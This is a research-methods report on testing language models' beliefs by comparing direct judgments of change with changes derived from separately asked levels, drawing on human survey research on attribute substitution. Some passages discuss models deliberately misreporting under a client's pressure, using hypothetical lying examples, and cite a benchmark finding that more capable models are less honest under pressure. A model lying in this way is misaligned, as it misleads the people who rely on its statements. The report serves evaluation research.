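# Testing a language model's beliefs by asking for the same quantity in two ways

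## What the test compares and what a disagreement could mean

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer questions about how something has changed or which of two things is larger. A researcher can usually ask for the same information in another way. For example, instead of asking for the change, the researcher can ask for the values before and after and subtract one from the other. If the model has a settled belief about the change, both methods should give the same answer. If the answers differ, the model may have answered an easier question than the one it was asked.

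In an invented example, a researcher asks a model for last year's unemployment rate and gets 4.4%, then asks for the current rate and gets 4.0%. In a separate conversation that includes neither figure, the researcher asks whether unemployment has risen or fallen since last year, and the model answers that it has risen.

That last answer is a *direct judgment*, the answer to a single question that asks for a change or comparison. The 4.4% and the 4.0% are *levels*, the answers to separate questions that each ask for the value of one thing at one time. The researcher, not the model, subtracts one level from the other to get a *derived quantity*, here a fall of 0.4 percentage points. The *gap* is the direct judgment minus the derived quantity, with both on the same scale.

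"Risen" gives a direction but no size, so the researcher can compare it only with the direction of the derived change. If a rise counts as +1, no change as 0 and a fall as −1, the gap is 1 − (−1) = 2, the largest possible. If the model had answered that unemployment was up by 0.3 points, the gap would be 0.3 − (−0.4) = 0.7 points. The direction-only scale treats a derived fall of 0.1 points the same as a fall of 4, even though a fall of 0.1 might well turn into a rise if the researcher asked again.

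The same arithmetic works for probabilities and for comparisons, such as asking which of two rivers is longer and then asking for each length. If a model gives a bill a 70% chance of passing and elsewhere gives it a 45% chance of failing, the derived chance of passing is 55% and the gap is 15 points.

### Three steps, and how to skip two of them

Comerford and Soll (2025), in *Partisan bias, attribute substitution, and the benefits of an indirect format*, ran this comparison on American survey respondents. They explain that a considered answer to a question about change requires the respondent to judge conditions today (the target), judge conditions in the past (the reference point), and compare the two. Asking for levels prompts the respondent to make the first two judgments, and the researcher then compares them. The direct question leaves all three steps to the respondent, and we can't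 tell from a one-word reply whether they compared anything.

Someone asked whether the economy is getting better or worse might stop before making the comparison. The question immediately brings to mind a judgment of the target, such as that things are bad or pay is too low. If they answer from that judgment without considering the reference point, they will report a weak but recovering economy as getting worse.

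The psychologists Kahneman and Frederick (2002) named this process *attribute substitution* in *Representativeness Revisited*. A person answers an easier related question in place of the one asked, without noticing. Kahneman (2018) writes in the text of a Nobel lecture that this happens when the attribute in question is hard to call to mind and a related one is easy. For example, someone asked to estimate what proportion of long-distance relationships break up within a year may in effect report how easily they can think of quick break-ups.

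The best evidence that people do this comes from an experiment about a fictitious graduate student, Tom W., whose personality sketch made him sound like a specialist in one of the less popular fields. One group ranked nine fields by how closely Tom resembled their typical student. Another group estimated how many students each field had. A third group, all graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be in each, after the researchers had warned them that the sketch was based on tests of dubious validity. With such poor evidence, the third group should have favored the larger fields. That would have moved their ranking away from the resemblance ranking, which had a correlation of −0.65 with estimated field size. Instead, the likelihood and resemblance rankings had a correlation of 0.97, so these students answered a question about similarity even though they knew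 what probability was.

Substitution can also produce answers that break the rules of logic. In a companion study about a woman called Linda, 89% of respondents ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". It cannot be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. When a separate group ranked the descriptions by resemblance, 85% gave the same order, which makes sense for that question.

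Applying Kahneman and Frederick's definition to language models calls for two cautions. First, the definition leaves out some familiar biases. Anchoring, where a number seen beforehand shifts an estimate towards it, doesn't count, because the person is still estimating the right attribute. So a *cue*, meaning a surface feature such as fame or order of mention that can influence an answer without determining it, may distort a model's judgment without changing which question the model answers. Second, the words "without noticing" have a fairly clear meaning for people, but it is unclear what noticing would amount to for a model. It is safer to claim only that the model's direct answer follows the easier question.

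In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a question that spread on social media in February 2026, which was whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. Li and colleagues tested seven open-weight models (models whose parameters are public) at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a coffee shop, where walking a short way is sensible. In all seven, the preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way on both errands. The need to bring the car shifted the preference towards driving by a roughly constant amount, but in six of the models this shift was too small to change the recommendation at short distances. The seventh got the car wash right, but mainly because it had little preference for walking even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away.

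The paired test can also miss a model like that last one. If unemployment is high and rising, a model that answers "worse" only because unemployment is bad will match the levels it gives, so a gap of zero doesn't show that the model made the comparison.

### What "belief" means here

This report uses *belief* to mean a stable disposition to answer and act as if something were true. For example, a model believes that unemployment has fallen if it says so when the question is worded in different ways, draws a falling line when a user asks for a chart, and keeps its answer when a user asserts the opposite. Having a belief in this sense does not imply that the model is conscious.

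Dispositionalists hold that believing something is, roughly, being disposed to act as though it is true, which includes assenting to it, accepting what follows from it and relying on it in one's plans (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Belief*, 2006). The working notion of belief here is one of the versions of this view that make no appeal to conscious experience, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) groups under the name "narrow dispositionalism". In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers uses the term "quasi-beliefs" instead. Readers who object to attributing beliefs to software can substitute that term without affecting the argument.

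A standard objection to dispositionalism is that what people do also depends on their other beliefs and desires. Someone who expects rain but enjoys getting wet will leave the umbrella at home. Likewise, a model told to play a banker in 1932 will describe soaring unemployment, which is very little evidence of how it would answer questions about today. A researcher comparing two answers therefore has to keep the rest of the situation the same.

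Some philosophers think belief requires more than behaviour. On the representational view, a believer must have an internal state that has the right content and plays the right role. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes conditions that a model's internal states must meet to count as belief-like. Paired questions can't settle whether a model meets these conditions, because the test uses only the model's answers.

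Researchers who look only at a model's answers disagree about what conflicting answers, like those in the unemployment example, show about belief. In *The MASK Benchmark*, a test of whether models lie, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a model's belief as the answer it gives when under no pressure to deceive, provided that the answer is consistent with its responses to related questions. If the responses conflict, they record "no belief", so the model in the example would have no belief about the trend. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat a belief as a hidden quantity that any single answer reflects only noisily, so a model could have a belief and still sometimes contradict itself. They found that for the most capable models, a single inferred number per case predicted answers across 16 differently worded prompts fairly well.

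The second approach seems more useful here because it allows for degrees. A *shallow belief* is an answer that depends on how the question is worded and does not hold up when challenged or carry over to related questions and actions. The model's answer of "risen" would be shallow if a slight rewording changed it to "fallen" and it had no effect on the charts and forecasts the model later produced. But the levels could be shallow instead, if the model recited those figures on request and used them for nothing else. A gap shows the dependence on wording, but to find out whether an answer holds up and carries over, researchers also have to challenge the model and give it tasks that depend on the answer.

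### Five explanations for the same gap

Substitution is only one way to end up with 4.4%, 4.0% and "risen".

The simplest explanation for a disagreement is random variation. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, points out that asking a model for probabilities in separate calls adds the variation between calls to the comparison. Questions that force a choice make this worse. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models graded pairs of responses, and the average scores within a pair differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. Neither difference was statistically significant, but when the same models had to pick a winner, the winner often changed on repetition. The remedy is to ask each question many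 times and average the answers, because a gap that is only noise will shrink towards zero as the number of repetitions grows.

A disagreement could also mean that the model interpreted the two questions differently. Suppose unemployment was 4.4% last year, 3.9% last month and 4.0% now. A model that reports these figures and answers yes to "has it risen?" is correct if it takes the question to mean "since last month?" To test for this, the researcher states the measure, the country and both dates in every question and checks whether the disagreement disappears. Kahneman considered the same explanation for human errors and granted that it sometimes holds, since one can reasonably take a question about who will win a basketball game as a question about which team is stronger. He found it implausible as a general account because educated people do not think that probability is the same as similarity,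 and they revise or abandon their answer when they notice that they have confused the two.

*Persistent disagreement* is the part of a gap that remains when the questions are reworded and random variation is removed. It still has at least three possible sources.

One possible explanation is missing knowledge. The model may have never learned last year's rate and made up a plausible one, in which case the derived fall of 0.4 points is worthless. Checking the levels against official records, over many items, will show whether this is the problem. Often it isn't. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) asked ten open models questions such as which of two rivers was longer or which of two cities had more people, and separately asked for the figures. The figures implied the right answer considerably more often than the models chose it directly. These models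 were small by current standards, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, but the result shows that a model can have good enough numbers and still choose wrongly.

If the model is substituting an easier question, its direct judgment should follow the answer to that question. For example, a model that reports "bad" as "worse" will answer "risen" for countries with high unemployment and "fallen" for countries with low unemployment, whichever way the rates moved. The strongest evidence of substitution would be that changing a suspected cue changes the direct judgment while the levels stay the same.

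Finally, the gap could come from deliberate misreporting. Suppose the model's instructions come from an opposition party's campaign office, and "risen" is the answer that suits the client. Removing that pressure should then close the gap, and reversing the pressure should reverse the gap, whereas a gap caused by substitution should mostly remain. Human respondents can have similar motives, so Comerford and Soll had to rule out partisan cheerleading before they could conclude that substitution was the cause.

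These explanations can overlap, so finding one cause doesn't rule out the others. For example, a shortcut is more useful to a model that has only partly learned the levels.

### Coherence, accuracy and honesty

A contradiction shows that a model's answers are incoherent, which is different from being inaccurate or dishonest. *Coherence* means that a set of answers follows the rules of logic, arithmetic or probability that link them. *Accuracy* means that the answers match the facts. *Honesty*, as Ren and colleagues use the word, means that what a model states matches what it believes. Each can occur without the other two. In the examples that follow, the true rates are 4.4% last year and 4.0% now.

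A model can be coherent without being honest. For example, it might give the correct unemployment rates whenever someone asks neutrally, but write for the opposition campaign that unemployment went from 4.0% to 5.0% and has therefore risen. The conclusion follows from the figures, but the model is lying about the figures.

Checking only whether a statement is accurate can miss that it contradicts what the model believes. Suppose a model wrongly believes that the unemployment rate rose from 4.0% to 4.4%. A government press office wants good news, so the model writes a release with a headline saying that unemployment has fallen, but includes the two mistaken figures. The headline happens to be true, but it contradicts both the figures and the model's belief.

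A model can be honest without being accurate or consistent. Suppose that, with nobody pressing it toward either answer, a model says the unemployment rate was 5.1% last year and is 4.7% now, but when asked separately, says unemployment has risen. Both figures are wrong, unemployment has not risen, and the answers contradict each other, but the model has said nothing it believes to be false.

If the levels and the direct judgment concern the same quantity over the same period and they conflict, at least one of them is false. The conflict does not show which one, nor does it imply that either answer was dishonest. In practice, more accurate models are not necessarily more honest. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that those trained with more computing power were generally more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and, if anything, less honest under pressure (−0.60).

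## How survey researchers developed the test on people

Psychologists compared direct judgments with derived ones long before anyone tried it on language models, mainly to study how people rate themselves against others. *Biases in Social Comparative Judgments* (Chambers and Windschitl, 2004) reviews this work. In the "direct method", researchers ask people how they compare with others, and in the "indirect method", they ask people to rate themselves and others separately, then subtract one rating from the other. If people judge without bias, a large group's answers should average "about the same" on the direct scale and zero on the indirect one, unless the trait is very unevenly distributed.

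### Comparing oneself with others

On most desirable traits, people on average claim to be above average, and the direct method tends to show more of this bias than the indirect one. Vanity doesn't explain all the results. People tend to rate themselves below average at hard skills such as programming a computer, and the bias also appears when nobody's pride is at stake. In an experiment by Giladi and Klar, which Windschitl, Conybeare and Krizan (2008) describe in *Direct-Comparison Judgments*, participants smelled six pleasant soaps and then compared one of them, drawn at random, with the rest. They tended to rate it as better, and participants who smelled six unpleasant soaps tended to rate the chosen one as worse. A randomly chosen soap is on average no better or worse than the rest of its set, so the participants seem to have judged how pleasant the soap was instead of comparing it with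 the others.

Klar and Giladi found a similar pattern for happiness. When people judged how content they were compared with others, their answers closely followed how content they said they were and had little to do with how content they thought others were.

Chambers and Windschitl divide a comparative judgment into three stages. A person gathers information about the target and the reference group, evaluates each separately, then combines the two evaluations. Bias can enter at any stage, so even someone who evaluates both fairly may give the target too much weight when combining the evaluations. The wording of the question can shift that weight. When Eiser and colleagues asked students how they would do in an exam compared with typical students, the students expected to do much better. When the question was how typical students would do compared with them, the bias was weaker, and the answers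 reflected what the students thought of both themselves and typical students.

*The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) combined 291 samples with more than 950,000 participants. The average bias was 0.91 standard deviations in studies that used the direct method and 0.70 in studies that used the indirect one. These were mostly different studies, so other differences between them could explain some of the gap. In seven samples that covered both easy and hard abilities, people placed themselves 1.10 standard deviations above average on the easy ones and 0.52 below average on the hard ones.

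A bias of 0.70 is still large, so asking separately doesn't guarantee an unbiased comparison. Subtraction removes only the errors that affect both ratings equally. If someone overrates their own honesty by two points and rates everyone else correctly, the difference will be off by two points.

Moore and Small (2007) argue in *Error and Bias in Comparative Judgment* that such one-sided errors can even be reasonable. A person who got full marks on an easy quiz knows their own score but has to guess everyone else's. Nobody can have done better and some people probably did worse, so a slightly lower guess is sensible. By the same reasoning, a person who got nothing right would guess that others did better. The derived comparison depends on how much the person knows about each side. A language model that knows far more about a famous river than about an obscure one could have the same problem.

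### The judgment or the answer scale?

Moore (2007) argued in *When good = better than average* that people may compare themselves with others well enough and go wrong only when they choose an answer. The scales in this research often run from "well below average" to "well above average" without defining how much better counts as "well above". Someone who got nine out of ten on an easy quiz has to decide what the labels mean, and having done well makes them choose a higher one. If that is the cause, a question with a clear numerical answer should reduce the bias.

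In Moore's first experiment, 139 students took an easy or a hard trivia quiz and then compared themselves with others. When they answered on a verbal scale, the quiz's difficulty accounted for 29% of the variation in their answers. When they estimated what percentage of people had scored below them, it accounted for 14%. Moore also made the comparison indirectly, by subtracting each student's estimate of an opponent's score from their estimate of their own, and difficulty accounted for 17% of the variation in the result. The direct question was no more prone to bias from difficulty than the indirect one, as long as its answer had a definite meaning, as a percentage does.

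Later experiments removed ignorance and vanity as possible causes of the bias. In the last of them, 114 students saw the scores of two other people, 8 and 9 on an easy quiz or 1 and 2 on a hard one, and rated each person against the other on a seven-point scale. If one person is rated above the midpoint of 4, the other should be rated equally far below it, so the two ratings should average 4. With the labels "much worse", "same" and "much better", they averaged 4.27 for the easy quiz and 3.96 for the hard one. With the labels "3 points worse", "same score" and "3 points better", they averaged 4.03 and 3.97, which is not a statistically significant difference. The students had all the information they needed, and their numerical answers show that they could use it. But the effect of the verbal labels was small, about a third of a point, and Moore does not claim that it explains the whole bias.

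Windschitl and colleagues argue that people really do give the reference group too little weight, and the answer scale alone can't easily explain the results of one of their experiments. Participants saw sets of five items and compared one item with the other four, on a scale from −3 to +3. The researchers varied when they revealed which item to judge. For high-quality sets, participants who knew from the start rated the item about equal to the rest (0.03). Those who found out only after viewing the whole set rated it higher than the rest (0.18, or 0.24 if the other items had faded from view). The separate ratings didn't show this shift. In all three conditions, participants rated the single item 0.44 to 0.49 points below the other four. Vague labels can't explain the shift, because every group used the same scale. Windschitl and colleagues attribute it to attention, since a late announcement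 leads people to look at the chosen item just before they judge it.

Both explanations can be true, since attention can distort the judgment while vague labels distort the answer. So if a direct judgment on a scale from "much worse" to "much better" disagrees with a pair of levels, the gap is weak evidence of attribute substitution. The evidence is stronger if both answers are in points or percentages.

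### From other people to other times

Comerford and Soll extended the method from comparisons between people to comparisons between dates. They ran their first study in April 2012, when the United States was recovering from a deep recession. Unemployment had fallen from 9% to 8.2% over the previous year and would fall to 7.5% over the next.

The researchers randomly assigned 518 Americans to one of two formats. One group said directly whether the country's financial situation had got better or worse over the past year, and whether it would get better or worse over the next. The other group rated how good or bad times had been a year earlier, were now, and would be a year later. The researchers counted a higher rating for the later date as "better".

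| Period and format | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past year, direct | 24% | 23% | 53% |
| Past year, derived | 44% | 39% | 17% |
| Next year, direct | 39% | 22% | 39% |
| Next year, derived | 58% | 36% | 6% |

Over half the people who answered directly wrongly said that things had got worse, while only 17% of the other group gave ratings that implied this. The direct format also produced more pessimistic answers about household finances and spending, a neighbor's finances and a nearby workplace.

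The parties were also further apart in direct forecasts than in derived ones. If "better" counts as +1, "same" as 0 and "worse" as −1, direct forecasts averaged −0.44 among Republicans and 0.41 among Democrats, a difference of 0.85. Derived forecasts averaged 0.49 among Republicans and 0.65 among Democrats, a difference of 0.16. For the past year, the difference was 0.74 with direct answers and 0.36 with derived ones.

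Comerford and Soll think party loyalty affects how people see the economy at every date, so most of its influence cancels when one rating is subtracted from the other. Among partisans who rated the present and the coming year, being a Democrat correlated at 0.50 with the average of the two ratings but only 0.12 with their difference. The evidence is weaker for the past year, where the correlations were 0.44 and 0.28, and chance could explain the gap between them.

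Two features of the design may make the indirect format look better than it is. The economy was improving throughout, so people who habitually rate later dates more highly would have seemed well informed. Respondents also gave all their ratings of the economy on one screen, so someone who had just rated the present a 4 could choose a rating for next year by deciding whether the economy would improve, which is the direct question. Asking a language model for each rating in a separate conversation prevents this.

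### Random noise and partisan cheerleading

A derived trend depends on two answers, so an error in either can distort it. But if the ratings had been pure noise, they would have implied decline as often as improvement. Instead, 58% of the derived forecasts implied improvement and 6% implied decline, so Comerford and Soll conclude that noise in the indirect format did not cause the gap. Random error in the direct answers could explain why the direct forecasts split evenly, 39% to 39%, but not why the direct answers about the past year favored the wrong answer, "worse", by 53% to 24%.

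The other rival explanation is cheerleading, in which people say what flatters their party without believing it. Party differences on factual questions shrink when researchers pay people for correct answers, which is some evidence that cheerleading happens. A direct question makes it easy. With separate ratings, a loyal supporter of the government would have to rate the present highly and also remember to rate the past lower.

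Comerford and Soll tested this explanation by looking at Democrats. Barack Obama, a Democrat, was president, so cheerleading should have made Democrats' direct forecasts more optimistic than their derived ones. But their direct forecasts were less optimistic, averaging 0.41 compared with 0.65 for the derived ones. The same thing happened in a later survey. Substitution explains this pattern, since many Democrats also felt bad about the economy after the financial crisis.

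This is a good argument that cheerleading was not the main cause of the gap, but cheerleading may still have contributed to the difference between the parties. Direct forecasts were lower than derived ones by 0.24 among Democrats and 0.93 among Republicans. Substitution alone could produce both figures if Republicans felt worse about the economy. But substitution could also have lowered both parties' forecasts by about 0.59, with cheerleading then raising Democrats' forecasts and lowering Republicans' by about 0.35. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by paying respondents for accuracy in both formats and checking whether the party difference in the direct answers shrinks.

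### Asking for the change in points

In their second pair of studies, Comerford and Soll asked for numbers, which largely avoids Moore's objection. They asked 1,177 Republicans and Democrats how Donald Trump's approval rating had changed over a year, and another 507 how Joe Biden's favorability rating had changed over three months. Everyone judged the change directly, by saying whether the rating was higher or lower and by how many points, and also estimated the levels, by saying how many people out of 100 approved at each date.

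Trump's rating had actually risen by 4 points and Biden's had fallen by 3. The root mean squared error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, was 18.4 points for the direct judgments about Trump and 10.5 for the derived ones. For Biden, the errors were 27.7 and 16.3 points. Democrats who answered directly thought on average that Biden's rating had risen by 19 points. Democrats' separate estimates were closer to the truth but still wrong.

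The indirect format was clearly more accurate in both cases, but still inaccurate. Someone who guessed "no change" would have been off by only 4 points for Trump and 3 for Biden. The surveys didn't allow that answer, and respondents who entered the same number for both dates were told to change it.

### The trend-and-level regression

Because each person had answered both ways, Comerford and Soll could check what the direct judgments depended on. Let t1 be the level someone gives for the earlier date, t2 the level for the later date, and D the direct judgment. The regression finds the values of a, b and c that best fit

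D = a + b × (t2 − t1) + c × (t1 + t2)/2

The first bracket is the derived trend. The last term contains the average of the two levels, which Comerford and Soll call the "indirect level".

For a coherent respondent, D is t2 − t1, so b is 1 and both a and c are 0. If this person thinks approval rose by 4 points, D is 4 whether they think it rose from 20 to 24 or from 70 to 74.

Now take someone who answers "is it good now?" by reporting how far the current level is from a neutral 50. Their direct judgment is t2 − 50. The current level equals the average level plus half the trend, so

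D = −50 + 0.5 × (t2 − t1) + 1 × (t1 + t2)/2

If a respondent rates the economy at 30 last year and 40 now, the derived trend is +10 and the average level is 35. Their direct judgment is −50 + 5 + 35 = −10, so they report a decline even though their ratings show an improvement.

For this person, the coefficient on the average level, c, is 1, which reveals the substitution. The coefficient on the trend, b, is 0.5 even though they never thought about the past, because the current level is part of the trend. A positive b alone therefore doesn't show that people compared the present with the past.

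For Trump, the published estimates are b = 0.575, c = 0.584 and a = −25.5. For Biden, they are b = 1.144, c = 0.417 and a = −16.1. In both studies c is many standard errors from zero. The Trump estimates give very different predictions for three people who all think that his approval rose by 4 points:

| Approval a year ago | Approval now | Derived change | Predicted direct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
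| 20 | 24 | +4 | −10 |
| 40 | 44 | +4 | +1 |
| 70 | 74 | +4 | +19 |

Rearranging the equation gives the weight on each date separately. A coherent respondent gives the current level a weight of 1 and the past level a weight of −1. The weights were about 0.87 and −0.28 for Trump, and 1.35 and −0.94 for Biden. The past therefore counted about a third as much as the present for Trump and about 70% as much for Biden. These are averages, so they are consistent with everyone partly neglecting the past, or with some people comparing the two dates properly and others ignoring the past.

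The average level also leaves most of the variation in the direct judgments unexplained. Adding it to the regression raised the share explained from 10% to 19% for Trump and from 40% to 44% for Biden.

Misreading the question could also produce a positive c. The direct question asked "how many more" people out of 100 approved, so someone who missed the word "more" would have entered the approval rating itself. The researchers explained the polls and quizzed everyone beforehand, but they let people who failed the quiz continue. And if people did substitute an easier question, the regression doesn't show which one. Comerford and Soll say it could have been how the politician made people feel or what came to mind about him.

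### When the levels are noisy

Researchers studying self-comparison had used similar regressions, and Moore and Small showed how such regressions can mislead. Suppose all the students in a class know their own height and the class average, and correctly say whether they are taller or shorter than average. They all give the same figure for the average, so it can't explain differences between their answers. The regression would make it look as if they had ignored the average, even though they had all used it.

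The class-height problem arises when the reference ratings vary much less than the target ratings. Comerford and Soll report that the correlation between the derived trend and the average level was 0.02 for Trump and −0.09 for Biden. This correlation is exactly zero when the ratings for the two dates vary equally, and both values are close to zero, so the problem doesn't apply here.

Random error in the levels is a more serious threat. Respondents may compare the two dates correctly but state each level a few points off. The derived trend combines both errors, so it is a noisy measure of the change they have in mind, and the regression underestimates b. If people who think approval is high also tend to think it is rising, the average level will capture some of the trend that the noisy measure missed, making c positive even though nobody substituted anything.

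If errors are equally large at both dates, the false c has the same sign as the correlation between the derived trend and the average level, and is zero when that correlation is zero. Such noise would therefore add almost nothing to c for Trump and would make c slightly negative for Biden.

But people may well remember last year's approval less accurately than they know today's. Then a correlation near zero is less reassuring, because the uneven errors can hide a real correlation between trend and level. Even so, noise could explain only part of c in the Trump study. The study's standard errors imply that the trend and the average level varied by about the same amount. If noise alone had reduced b from 1 to 0.575, it could have created a false c of at most about half the reduction, or 0.21, even if all the error were in the past ratings. The actual c was 0.584. For Biden, b was above 1, so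 there is no sign that noise had reduced it.

The final study is more exposed to this problem. In June 2012, 610 people forecast business conditions both ways, judging them directly on a seven-point scale from "much worse" to "much better" and rating the two levels from 0 to 100. Comerford and Soll reduced both forecasts to better, same or worse, and found b = 0.728 and c = 0.009 for each point of average level. Someone whose ratings averaged 70 would score 0.36 higher on the direct forecast than someone with the same derived forecast whose ratings averaged 30.

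In the final study, the correlation between the derived forecast and the average level was 0.28, so noise would push c in the direction that substitution predicts. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that noise strong enough to lower b from 1 to 0.728 would create a c of about 0.003, a third of the observed effect. Moore's objection could also apply, because the study used a verbal scale. The study therefore adds some support for substitution, but the main evidence is still the Trump and Biden estimates.

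Averaging repeated answers should remove most of this noise in a language model. It works less well on people because they tend to remember their first answer.

### Asking investors for prices or returns

Researchers can make a similar comparison in financial surveys. If a share costs $100 today, forecasting a price of $108 in a year is the same as forecasting an 8% return, leaving aside dividends. Respondents who forecast the return judge the change directly, while those who forecast the price give a level from which the researcher can work out the change.

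Glaser, Iliewa and Weber (2016), in *Thinking about Prices versus Thinking about Returns in Financial Markets*, ran three studies with participants of varying expertise. People who forecast returns had higher expectations than people who forecast prices. The format of past data had the opposite effect, with charts of past returns leading to lower expectations than charts of past prices. Experience did not prevent these effects, but cognitive reflection, the tendency to check an intuitive first answer, reduced them. This is consistent with the idea that people give an easy answer when they don't stop to check it, but it doesn't show whether they were answering an easier question, or which one.

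The format can also change how confident people seem. In *Framing Effects in Stock Market Forecasts*, Glaser, Langer and colleagues (2005) found that people expected less volatility when they forecast returns than when they forecast prices. They underestimated volatility in general, so asking for returns made their overconfidence worse. The effect was weaker among people with more financial education.

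Asking directly about change made these investors more optimistic, but it made Comerford and Soll's respondents more pessimistic about the economy. Researchers therefore can't correct direct judgments by adding or subtracting a fixed amount, and have to measure the gap separately for each kind of question.

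## Asking the paired questions and separating contradiction from noise

Writing questions whose answers have to agree is harder than asking them, since it is easy to ask a language model each question in a new conversation, as many times as needed.

### Writing a pair

Every pair of questions needs an *identity*, a rule that holds whatever the facts are, to link the two. Four identities cover most cases.

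| Identity | Direct question | Separate questions | Derived quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | By how many points has unemployment changed? | The rate at each date | Later rate minus earlier rate |
| Order | Which river is longer? | The length of each river | The river with the larger figure |
| Ratio | By what percentage has the city grown? | The population at each date | Later population divided by earlier, minus 1 |
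| Total probability | How likely is the factory to close? | How likely it is to lose its main contract, and how likely it is to close if it does and if it doesn't | Each chance of closing, weighted by the chance of that case, then added up |

Two answers can contradict each other only if the quantities are logically related. "Murders fell" and "the city became more dangerous" are compatible answers, because danger includes more than murder. When a test uses the law of total probability, the cases must cover every possibility without overlapping, or the weighted sum won't equal the direct probability even for a coherent model.

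Every question in the set should repeat the same date, unit and definition. "The US unemployment rate, seasonally adjusted, in October 2025" is clumsy but precise. "Last year's unemployment" could mean an annual average or the figure for twelve months ago, and "now" could mean the end of the model's training data. Units can also be ambiguous. A rise from 4.0% to 4.4% is a rise of both 0.4 percentage points and 10%, so a model that answers "10%" may be correct. Ready-made questions need screening too. Jhang screened 60 estimation questions from an existing collection and found 24 unusable: 19 had no factual answer, 3 had ambiguous units or quantities, and 2 came with doubtful answers.

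Both questions should also use the same answer scale, because changing the scale can change the answer by itself. Jhang had four models solve probability problems on a scale from 0 to 100 and on scales ending at 13 or 15, then converted everything to percentages. The average error was 7 to 12 points higher on the shorter scales, depending on the scale and on how the problem presented its figures. A researcher who took the direct judgment on one scale and the levels on another could easily mistake the effect of the scale for a contradiction. Asking for several estimates instead of one can also increase the error. On a similar set of problems, the average error was 5.1 points when the models gave one probability and 10.5 when they gave several with weights.

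Some pairs agree for uninteresting reasons. If the factory has a 30% chance of closing whether or not it loses the contract, the weighted sum is 30% however badly the model judges the chance of losing the contract. In *Latent Coherence*, a study of total probability in seven models, Potash (2026) therefore kept only items where the two conditional chances differed by at least 10 to 15 points. The target and the weights also had to lie between 10% and 90%, since nearly all answers agree close to 0 or 1. Answers also agree easily when the model only has to calculate. Jhang's base-rate problems supplied every figure in a table, and GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were off by about 0.002 points, which leaves almost no room for a gap.

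For questions about change, the main danger is a small change in a large number. Suppose a city grew from 1,000,000 people to 1,050,000, and the model gives the earlier figure as 1,020,000. This 2% error cuts the derived growth from 5% to 2.9%. It is better to choose changes that are large compared with the errors the model usually makes about levels. The set should also include quantities that are high but falling and low but rising, because a model that guesses the direction of change from the current level alone will get the high and rising and the low and falling cases right.

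### Separate conversations or a shared one

In a shared conversation, the model's earlier answers are part of its input. Once it has written 4.4% and 4.0%, it can answer whether unemployment has risen just by comparing those two numbers. Comerford and Soll's respondents could also compare their answers, because they rated the economy at several dates on one screen.

Jhang measured how much this matters, using 20 character sketches in the style of the Linda problem. One describes Tomasz, who hikes nearly every weekend with a camera and a field guide and records every bird species he sees. Each sketch came with a statement that fitted the person (A) and a less likely one (B), such as driving a long-haul truck for a living. Jhang asked each model for the probability of A, of B, of both and of at least one, either in four separate calls or together in a single call. The score is the probability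 of both minus the probability of B, which, as with Linda, can't be above zero if the answers are coherent.

| Model | Separate calls | One call | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −1.4 | −3.9 | 2.5 (1.2 to 3.9) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1.5 | −3.8 | 2.3 (1.3 to 3.5) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 0.1 | −3.3 | 3.4 (1.1 to 6.1) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | −1.1 | −4.5 | 3.3 (1.2 to 5.9) |
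| gpt-oss-120b | 9.6 | −7.8 | 17.4 (9.8 to 25.6) |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0 | −2.8 | 15.8 (9.4 to 22.9) |

All figures are average percentage points. The two open models at the bottom broke the rule by about 10 and 13 points in separate calls, which a researcher who asked only the joint question would have missed. For the stronger models, the shift was real but smaller than the 5 points Jhang had set in advance as the smallest effect worth caring about. Their averages were close to zero or below it whether the questions were asked jointly or separately, though individual sketches can still violate the rule when the average is below zero. The results for the two open models are only descriptive because Jhang had not preregistered this test for them.

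The experiment can't show why the joint question helps because, as Jhang points out, the design changes two things at once. The joint question makes the rule easier to notice, and it also puts all the numbers in one reply.

Shared reasoning can produce agreement too. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. So two answers that follow the same reasoning will tend to agree, even if the model would have answered quite differently after reasoning again from scratch.

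Separate conversations are therefore the right choice for the main test, and they don't seem to make the answers less accurate. Jhang asked four models for the probabilities of three options, exactly one of which had to be true. After rescaling each set of answers to add up to 100%, Jhang found an average error of 7.0 points with separate conversations and 7.4 with a joint question, a difference well within chance. Telling the models beforehand that the three probabilities had to add up to 100% gave a larger error, 8.7 points.

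Asking both questions in the same conversation is still a useful follow-up. If the gap disappears when the model's own figures are in the context, the model can apply the rule but doesn't when it gets the direct question alone. If the gap remains, the model may be treating the two questions as about different things, and it would be worth asking the model to define its terms.

Switching off web search and other tools, as Jhang did, keeps the model from looking up the levels, which would make the test partly a measure of the search engine. Mixing the direct and separate questions in random order guards against changes to the model during the test. Companies change their models without notice, and Jhang recorded the published settings for GPT-6.1 Sol switching between two versions within minutes. If all the direct questions run on Monday and all the separate questions on Tuesday, an update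 on Monday night could look like a contradiction.

### Stated answers and token probabilities

A researcher can also get a probability from a model without asking for one. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, meaning a word or part of a word. If the question is whether unemployment has risen, a researcher with access to these probabilities can read off the probability that the reply begins with "yes".

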